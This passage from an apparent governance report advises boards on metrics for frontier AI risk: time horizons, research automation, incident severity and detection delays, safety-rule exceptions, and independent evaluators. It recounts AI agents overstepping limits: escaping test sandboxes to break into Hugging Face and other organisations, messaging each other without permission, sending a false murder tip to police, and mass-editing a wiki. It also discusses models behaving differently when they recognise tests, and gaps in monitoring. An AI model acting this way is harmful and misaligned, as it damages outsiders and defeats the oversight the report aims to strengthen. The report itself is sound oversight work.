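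Naam (2026) makes this criticism most strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared data on real work inside OpenAI and Google with time horizons that forecasters had extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizon for the best model of September 2026 was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's estimate for its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

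Much of this gap seems to come from the extrapolation. METR's 27 hours in November was the horizon at 50 percent success. If b is still about 0.59, the matching 80 percent horizon is 2.6 hours, which is 13 times OpenAI's figure rather than 133 times. Another part may come from requests that nobody could have completed, an objection that Naam's article also takes up. If 15 percent of real requests failed whatever their length, the formula would cut the 80 percent horizon from 2.6 hours to about 15 minutes. The 15 percent is an assumption, so this only shows that the two sets of data could be compatible. Either way, Naam is right that a horizon on test tasks is a poor guide to how much of a company's actual work AI can do, so a board needs data from that work to judge it.

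A different criticism concerns the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They also see no reason to expect that, for tasks longer than today's, difficulty will rise by the same amount with each doubling in length. The same number of doublings could therefore represent a larger or smaller gain in ability next year than this year.

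The human times are uncertain too. METR had no valid measurement for 29 percent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in the task lengths might lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60 percent. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with various assumptions about these times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but a large systematic error in the times would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

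This is more reassuring for a board that wants to follow the trend than for one that wants to set a threshold at a certain number of hours. At the current pace, an increase by a factor of 2.3 takes a little over four months, so a threshold of 100 hours could be triggered four months too early or too late, even if every test ran perfectly.

Critics also point out that AI has improved most where answers are easy to check. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but badly when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Results from METR's latest tasks support this. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America,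 welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the results.

Kinniment and colleagues reply that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well, and earlier METR work found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting levels. So the weakness in judgement is real but may not last. A board should ask for separate results on judgement tasks, because it would learn more about the future of AI research from a sudden improvement there than from another doubling on software tasks.

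### How much of AI research AI systems do

AI research automation is the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves. This work includes choosing ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. If AI does more of it, progress may speed up, and fewer people may understand how the company's models were built. Better models could then improve their successors even faster, a process called recursive self-improvement.

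Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track this. The table gives seven, with some of the paper's caveats and others that follow from the metrics' definitions.

| Metric | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | How much of the work AI could do | Test questions may have leaked into training data |
| People, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks | Whether people still improve the results | The outcome depends on the tasks and on the people's skill |
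| Staff surveys | How useful researchers find AI | People misjudge their own productivity |
| How researchers spend their time | Whether people are moving from doing research to checking it | Hours spent checking say little about how well people check |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI influences which models the company trains and releases | Staff may not know, or admit, how far they relied on AI |
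| Computing as a share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing researchers | The share also rises when chips become more expensive |
| List of what AI may do without approval | How much authority AI systems have | Permission to do something is not the same as doing it |

Chan and colleagues think no single metric is adequate and combinations are more informative. For example, growing use of AI in major decisions would be much more worrying if the number of defects in AI-produced work were also growing. They consider the spending share relatively easy to produce. It also suits a board particularly well, because an auditor can calculate it from the accounts without asking the research teams' opinion.

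Few companies have decided what they would do if such figures rose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has published data on productivity and on AI's role in development, but no thresholds at which the data would trigger limits. Choosing a threshold is hard because nobody knows how much automation is too much. A board can still set a level at which management must explain how people are checking the work.

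Surveys are the cheapest of these measures. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. Part of the difference comes from people doing extra tasks that AI has made quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though it adds little to the project. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 for March 2027.

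Even the lower figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points. In the new survey, seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public results from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, so the sample may also be unrepresentative. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and that they question managers or productivity researchers rather than the individuals themselves. A board that commissions a survey should ask about value, but it should be careful about relying on managers, who may want the company's investment in AI to look successful.

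Controlled experiments avoid relying on self-reports, but they have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported in February that its latest productivity experiment was unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not accurately time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a way around people's refusal to work without AI. METR randomly assigned each participant either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with a single task, so the figure is weak evidence. The design would suit a board well, because a company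 can repeat it with each new model and nobody has to give up AI.

### Google DeepMind's 88 percent

Google DeepMind offered a more direct measure in October 2026. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reports that about 88 percent of the company's code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

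The 88 percent figure is not enough to tell which account is more accurate. Suppose every code change used to take the same amount of human time. If AI now makes 12 percent of the changes alone, and people spend as long as before on each of the others, output per person rises by a factor of 1.14. If AI also halves the human time on the others, output per person rises by a factor of 2.3. In both cases, 88 percent of changes still need a human. "Steer" could also mean anything from giving a one-line instruction to spending a day on corrections. A board that adopts this measure should define it precisely and also ask for the human hours per change.

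Outside estimates of the overall effect are also uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration was due to AI, which they take to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Anthropic's directors could ask for that evidence, and a board in their position should do so.

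### Measuring the strongest internal model

METR publishes a time horizon only once a model is public, and warns that its list is not a complete record of the most capable models. A frontier developer's staff may use a stronger model for months before its release, and some models may never be released. Many of the risks begin before release. The model may already be writing code for its successor, thieves could steal it, and an agent based on it could cause damage by exceeding its permissions. A board that follows only the public figures will learn about a new level of capability after the company has had it for some time.

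The board should therefore receive the same measure for the strongest internal model and the strongest released one. It can express the difference in months of trend, meaning how long the field would take to cover that distance at its recent pace. With time horizons, the calculation is

gap in months = doubling time × log₂(internal horizon / released horizon)

If horizons double every 3.6 months, an internal model with a 54-hour horizon is 3.6 months ahead of a released model with a 27-hour horizon. With an 81-hour horizon, it would be 5.7 months ahead. For an index, the gap in months is the difference in points divided by the points gained per month. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) applied this method to METR's chart of Anthropic's models. Two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date, which is about three weeks of progress at the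 trend of 29 points a year. The user suspected that they were different versions of the same underlying models as the public ones. If so, the comparison would provide little evidence about any new generation Anthropic was training.

Stated this way, the gap is more reliable than either model's horizon, because an error that makes all the human times too long affects both horizons alike and largely cancels out. This works only if both models take the same tasks, with the same tools and computing budget, and the stronger model fails some of them.

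The number of months also depends on which trend the board uses. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models. The data show how badly each model predicts text from OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model next to the released ones, which shows that a developer can make this comparison in public. The measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A difference of 0.02 between two models would equal 11 months of progress at the old rate, but just under seven weeks at the new one. The board should fix the period over which it calculates the trend, and keep the original horizons or scores next to the result.

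A shrinking gap may mean that internal progress has slowed, or that the company has just released its most powerful model to the public, so it is not always good news. Directors can tell which has happened only if they see both horizons as well as the gap.

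## Measuring risk through incidents, safeguards and exceptions

The danger from a more capable model depends partly on its safeguards, so a board should see information about capabilities and safeguards together. It also needs a record of incidents. Known incidents at frontier developers are few, and companies often find them late, so directors can easily misread the count. They can learn more from tests of the safeguards and from a list of the exceptions the company has made to its own rules.

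### Pairing each risk with a safeguard

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI developers. A company first states its risk tolerance, the level of risk it will not exceed. It then picks key risk indicators, which most often measure what a model can do. It pairs each one with a key control indicator, which measures how well a safeguard works. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the safeguard must reach a stated strength. If it can't, the company pauses development until it can.

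Their fictional example uses Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges for AI. If a model scores 60 percent, the company must keep its security at level 3 on a scale of how hard the model is to steal. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent a year.

The reasoning behind such a pair is easiest to follow with invented numbers. Suppose the damage could happen only after a theft, so that

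yearly risk = chance of theft × chance that the thief causes the damage

While the model scores below 60 percent, experts put the thief's chance at 5 percent, and the company stays within its tolerance as long as the chance of theft is no more than 20 percent. Once the model passes 60 percent, the experts raise the thief's chance to 25 percent, and the limit on the chance of theft falls to 4 percent. The company must now meet a limit one-fifth as high, even though its security has not got worse. A dashboard that shows security as green and unchanged would not show this change.

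The weakness of this method is its reliance on expert estimates. If the thief's chance were actually 50 percent, the company would be taking twice the risk it had accepted, and Campos and colleagues concede that linking test scores to real damage remains difficult. Rough estimates are still useful because they make the company commit to stronger safeguards before it has a finished model and a release date to protect. Thresholds based on a single test also become outdated. Anthropic started with Cybench in February 2025 and has added newer tests as its models have improved, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

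OpenAI now has a rule of this kind, described in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company must monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol in every training run and evaluation where the model uses tools. For the Astra models, which may have critical hacking abilities, the rule also covers all other tool use. The control indicator is the share of this activity that is monitored, and the required level is 100 percent. A director can ask for that share without knowing how the monitor works.

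### What counts as an incident

OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents escaped an isolated environment during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The news led Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed milder cases, some on American government websites. In one case disclosed that month, Claude sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website.

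A single total would give the false tip the same weight as a break-in, so the board needs severity classes. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI events, comes from a scheme with two labels, incident and hazard. That is too coarse for a board. Four classes would be enough for most companies:

| Class | Rule | Example from 2026 |
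|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The system got past a limit but affected nobody outside the company | OpenAI's agents used an internal service to exchange messages without permission |
| Minor | It affected outsiders, who could undo the effect quickly and cheaply | The false tip to the Philadelphia police |
| Serious | It entered outsiders' systems, exposed private data or caused costly damage | The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models |
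| Critical | Someone died, an essential service failed, or the company could not shut the system down | None of these cases |

The rules classify incidents by their effects because judgements about a model's motives can change. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, in a fuller assessment, Anthropic attributed the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. If the classes had depended on motive, the incidents would have changed class even though nothing new had happened.

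Outsiders may also disagree with the company about an event. Anthropic described the October cases as having "minimal real-world impact", while the Philadelphia police called the case involving them "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. A board can accept classifying the tip as minor and still ask to see the complaint.

The definition must also specify whether to count incidents or the agents involved. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven test runs, each with a single copy of Claude. OpenAI's one incident involved about 700 agents, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic had four times as many incidents as OpenAI but only about a hundredth as many misbehaving agents.

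### Three clocks

For each incident, the board should know how long the company took to detect it, how long it then took to tell the directors, and how long it took to tell the people affected. The public accounts give most of the dates needed to work out the first and last of these times.

| Incident | Occurred | Company detected it | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins by Claude models | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July (two of the three organisations) |
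| Fourth break-in by a Claude model | January | August | By 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | No date reported | 7 October |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 21 July |

Anthropic was slow to discover the break-ins, though it told people quickly once it knew. The earliest of the three went unnoticed for 85 to 114 days, and the fourth for at least six months. The two organisations Anthropic first reached had not noticed anything either, so nobody else would have raised the alarm.

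The false tip shows why the time taken to notice an incident and the time taken to report it must be measured separately. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip 81 days after Claude sent it, and then found that their website had marked it as spam. Anthropic might have noticed the tip within a day and waited eleven weeks to tell the police, in which case it needs to report faster. Or it might have noticed the tip on 6 October and told them the next day, in which case it needs better monitoring.

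OpenAI's dates depend on what "detected" means. The nine days in the table run from the agents' first access to Hugging Face's servers to the day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in. By then Hugging Face had announced the break-in, and OpenAI, as a customer, had written to ask whether OpenAI's data were safe. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the internet without permission in late May, and the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the agents' unauthorised messages to one another. A board should start the detection clock when any employee or automated alert first records the event, even if no one understands it yet. Otherwise a company could report a shorter delay by being slow to recognise what it has seen.

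Neither Anthropic's July account nor OpenAI's summary gives the date when directors were informed. The ten days between the break-in at Hugging Face and its disclosure could easily fall between two board meetings, so for serious incidents the board needs to measure the time taken to inform directors in hours.

Averages can hide the worst delays, because they usually leave out cases that are still open. If a company told the people affected by three incidents after one, three and three days, but has kept quiet about a fourth for 40 days, the average for the closed cases is 2.3 days. The concern is realistic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier episode in which its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki. The report to the board should always include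 the longest delay still running.

### Reading small numbers

Suppose a company had two incidents in the first half of the year and five in the second. If nothing had changed, each of the seven would have been equally likely to fall in either half, like seven tosses of a coin. There are 128 possible sequences. Five of the seven incidents fall in the second half in 21 of these, six in 7 and all seven in 1, so the probability of five or more is

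(21 + 7 + 1) / 128 = 29/128, or about 23 percent

A rise like this would happen by chance almost one time in four. For that probability to fall below 5 percent, the count would have to rise from two incidents to nine, or from none to five.

The rate may still have changed. If it had doubled, five or more of the seven would fall in the second half 57 percent of the time. This result is about two and a half times as likely after a doubling as after no change, which justifies asking questions but is weak grounds for announcing a trend. The calculation is irrelevant to critical incidents, because a single one requires action.

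The coin-toss comparison assumes that incidents are independent, and they often aren't. Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in tests that the same outside partner had built with the same kind of misconfiguration, so they look more like the result of one fault than four unrelated accidents. The board should see the number of distinct causes next to the number of incidents, so that it does not mistake one bad supplier for a general decline or overlook several unrelated faults.

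Growth in use also complicates the comparison. Suppose outsiders suffered two incidents in the first half, when the company's agents worked 10 million hours, and five in the second, when they worked 30 million. The incident rate fell from 0.20 to 0.17 per million agent-hours, even though the number of incidents more than doubled. Management will prefer the rate when use is growing, so the board should ask for both the rate and the count.

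Incident rates are comparable only if the tests were run under similar conditions. Anthropic's July review found break-ins to real systems in 6 of 141,006 test runs, or one in 23,501. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. That is 21 percent, nearly 5,000 times the other rate. But the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which most of Anthropic's runs probably lacked, and "unsanctioned actions" covers more than break-ins. A company could also make its rate look reassuring by adding many harmless runs to the total.

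### When a higher count means better detection

The rise from two to five could also come entirely from better detection. If ten incidents happened in each half, and the company found 20 percent of them in the first and 50 percent in the second, it would report two and then five. It would report the same figures if the true number fell from 20 to 10 while its detection rate rose from 10 to 50 percent.

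Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 records, found three break-ins but missed some runs that had internet access. The company found a fourth break-in, from January, after it came across those runs in August while collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. The wider search made the total more trustworthy, and a board that punished the increase from three to four would have taught its staff to search less. Incidents should also count toward the period in which they happened, so that the January break-in raises the January figure and doesn't make the summer look worse than it was.

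A board can measure the monitoring team's detection rate by having someone plant staged violations in the logs without telling the team. If the team finds 10 of 20, its detection rate is about 50 percent, so a count of five real incidents detected suggests a true total of about ten. With only 20 staged violations, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent, so the total could be between 7 and 18, but that range is more informative than the count of five alone. The staged violations must resemble real ones, which is hard to arrange.

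Replaying old incidents is easier. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from its models' break-ins, but a separate monitor that reads models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That result probably overstates how well the monitoring works, since OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve it.

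### Testing the safeguards

Incidents reveal a weak safeguard only after it has failed. Independent tests can find the weakness earlier, and the simplest measure is the share of tests that find a serious one. If three of twelve tests this year found a serious weakness, the share is 25 percent.

The share depends heavily on how much effort the testers put in. Suppose a safeguard has a serious flaw that takes 40 hours to find on average, with an equal chance of success in every hour. An 80-hour test will find it about 86 percent of the time, and a 20-hour test about 39 percent. A company that shortened its tests would therefore report a large improvement without repairing anything. The board should set the hours, the testers' level of access and the meaning of "serious", and keep them the same from year to year.

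The number of days to repair a weakness shows whether the company acts on what the testers find. A weakness should count as repaired only when the original testers have tried to exploit it again and failed. OpenAI, for example, opened a security incident on 5 July and had rebuilt the affected internal service by 8 July, but agents regained unauthorised internet access through the same service that day. Counting only the days until the rebuild would have recorded a three-day repair.

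A safeguard's coverage matters as much as its strength. Before the July incident, OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of models in many of its most advanced training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but the monitors did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the break-in. Those tests combined a very capable model with reduced safeguards and tasks that required hacking. Monitoring that covers 90 percent of activity overall can still miss the 10 percent where it is most needed, so the board should ask for separate coverage figures for the riskiest activities.

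### Exceptions to the company's own rules

An exception is a company's departure from its own safety rules. The most useful exceptions to count are skipped tests, relaxed rules and missed deadlines. Boeing made exceptions when it delivered aircraft without a working sensor alert, starting more than a year before the first crash.

Exceptions can give a board earlier warning than incidents because many happen before any harm does. Most lead to nothing, so there are usually more of them than incidents, which makes a trend easier to see. A rise from two incidents to five happens by chance 23 percent of the time, but the same proportional rise in exceptions, from 20 to 50, would happen by chance only about once in 4,500 times. Exceptions occur in clusters, though, so the real chance is higher than that.

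Events in the weeks before the Hugging Face incident support the idea. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents that were communicating without permission. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the staff on duty decided not to stop the evaluation. If a rule had required them to stop, that decision would have appeared on a list of exceptions two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. But this is one case seen in hindsight, and nobody has published how many similar decisions turned out to be harmless.

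OpenAI has since introduced a rule that responders should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Exceptions to this rule are easy to count. A board could ask for the number of these alerts each quarter, and how many times the activity continued past 30 minutes when responders had not shown the alert to be false.

Some exceptions become so routine that people stop noticing them. Developers commonly switch off a model's usual safeguards for cybersecurity tests to find out what it can do without them. This is reasonable if the test environment is sealed. Anthropic acknowledged that carefully checking every internet connection before its tests would have helped to reveal the fault. The matching control indicator is the share of tests without safeguards in which someone confirmed beforehand that the environment was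 sealed.

A company can also lower its count of exceptions by making required tests optional, so that skipping them no longer counts. The board's list should therefore include every change to a safety rule and whether it made the rule stricter or looser. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, has sections on updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Directors should also be suspicious if a fast-growing company reports no exceptions for a long time, since staff may just have stopped recording them.

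### When models recognise a test

Many of a board's figures come from tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus for potential investors warns that its models have done this. It also warns that the company's monitoring does not cover all uses of its models, according to Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*. The August risk report lists as a limitation of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

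The effect on a test result can be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 percent of situations that it takes to be real, but in only 1 percent of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%

which is about a third of the real one. If the next model recognises 95 percent of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 1.2 percent. The company would report that misbehaviour had fallen by a third, when the model had only become better at spotting tests. Even if real misbehaviour had risen from 5 to 8 percent, the measured rate would be 1.35 percent and would still look like progress.

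The error can also go the other way. During its break-in, Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, and a model that thinks nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic later rebuilt part of the situation as a test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the result to the real world. A board should treat the fall from 80 to 30 percent as encouraging, but not as a measure of real risk.

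Testers can estimate the size of the problem by running the same task with stronger and weaker signs that it is real. Anthropic did this by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the record of its break-in and editing the evidence it saw. Making the environment look more real did not change the model's behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The difference in behaviour between the two versions would usefully supplement any safety score. A small difference is only partly reassuring, because the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

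Records of real use don't depend on convincing the model that a test is real, so each test-based indicator should be paired with one from real use, shown next to the share of use that the company monitors. If test results improve while incidents in real use become more frequent, the company may be detecting more of them, or the model may behave well mainly when it expects to be checked. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its break-ins, so a good test result alone doesn't justify relaxing a safeguard.

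## Who produces the figures if management does not

Many of the figures in the previous two sections come from a company's own logs, test results and accounts, so the board needs someone independent of the chief executive to produce them. The table lists six likely suppliers and the usual arrangement for each.

| Supplier | Who appoints and pays it | What it can see | Whom it reports to | What it may publish | How its independence can fail |
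|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | A board committee appoints its head; the company pays | In principle, everything | The board committee | Normally nothing | Executives influence its budget or its staff's careers |
| Outside evaluator | The company invites it; donors or the company pay | The models and documents the company shares | The company and the public | What its agreement allows | It needs the company's goodwill to keep its access |
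| Evaluator inside the company | As for an outside evaluator | Roughly what employees see | The company and the public | Its findings, after redactions | It grows close to the staff it judges |
| Hired auditor | Management or a board committee; the company pays | What the contract covers | Whoever hired it | Usually a short opinion | It wants to keep the contract or sell other services |
| Government institute | The government | What the company offers or the law requires | Officials and ministers | What the government decides, within its agreements | Political priorities change |
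| Staff survey or reporting line | A board committee; the company pays | What employees have noticed and will admit | The board committee | Normally nothing | Staff fear exposure, or own shares |

### Internal audit

An internal audit function is a team of employees that checks whether a company's risk management works. It reports to the board, usually through the board's audit committee. Most large listed companies have one, and Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues that AI developers should have one too. The argument builds on a common model of risk management in which the teams that build and sell a product manage its risks, specialists in fields such as security help and challenge them, and internal audit checks the work of both for the board.

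Schuett expects internal auditors to find safety practices that do not work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk, and act as a contact point for whistleblowers. Part of the case rests on studies of other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and may arise because well-run companies are more likely to have good auditors.

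Schuett also accepts that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise a bad practice. The auditors' lack of technical skill is probably the hardest of these problems to solve at a frontier developer. An auditor with no research background can confirm that a required test took place before a release, but may not notice that the testers gave the model too little time to show what it could do. Wells Fargo's auditors missed the bank's sales problem even though selling bank accounts is much easier to understand than training a model.

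The skills auditors need depend on what they examine. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, find that audits of a model itself require scarce AI safety specialists and go out of date quickly. Auditors with ordinary IT and security skills can check access controls, monitoring and incident response. Checking who may approve a release or override a rule takes even less technical knowledge. An ordinary audit team could therefore supply the dates of incidents, the share of activity the company monitors and the number of exceptions to its safety rules. To audit the models, Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

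A yearly audit would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of 110 days between major model releases, so a developer would release about three models between audits. Auditors can avoid this delay for any figure they count from logs by running the same query every month once the board has settled the definition.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires its signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage the largest risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The company still chooses who does the assessing.

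### METR's pilot at four companies

Outside evaluators have the technical skill that most auditors lack, but they depend on what the company shares. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied most of the evidence, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic did not pay for the work, but it could review and edit the summary.

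METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May, gave the evaluator more control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot, which went as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning.
2. Each company answered a questionnaire about what the models could do and how it used and monitored them.
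3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could release.
5. METR wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve.

METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start small operations without permission, but could not make them very hard to shut down. It tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

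METR was open about the weaknesses of the process. Before approving the release of its information, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says it made such choices partly because it needs good working relationships with the companies.

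A board could remove some of this pressure by commissioning the same work itself. The evaluator would then depend on a committee of directors for its access, and would not have to withhold the company's secrets from them. The private report is the most useful part for a board, and the board should require METR to send it to directors and management at the same time.

### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews

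Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

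METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research long before it could do all of it. Sixteen answers can establish little. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all say that a model cannot do a certain job, up to 17 percent of the whole staff might disagree, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

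METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. Management had reached the right answer with inadequate evidence, and a board that saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt that the same method would work for the next model.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during its checks. The review covers a different subject from the February criticisms, so it cannot show whether Anthropic had addressed them.

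METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the original subject again, this time with METR having much better access. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold by that date.

The disagreement is clearest in the estimates of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. The public version stated that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of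 Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public sentence was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.3 and would not have known how close the company was to the threshold. METR's 1.97 is the best available example of a figure that management would not have produced about itself, or at least would not have published. It came from Anthropic's own data, so the board of a similar company could get such a figure without new measurements.

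Anthropic partly addressed the February criticisms. METR had asked for evidence besides the survey, including indicators that would give earlier warning. By August the company was estimating how much AI accelerated its research, and had indicators of this kind. It also admitted to more uncertainty, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). But a disagreement remained over the threshold, and it may have grown since. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR reads METR's later assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". If management decides whether the company has crossed a threshold, it can delay the consequences by interpreting uncertain evidence in the company's favour. The board should have whoever supplies the figure also decide whether the threshold has been crossed.

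Published reviews also arrive late. METR's review appeared on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Time horizons now double in about that time. Directors therefore need the evaluator's findings before publication.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. The evaluators would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control, Nolan reports. By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

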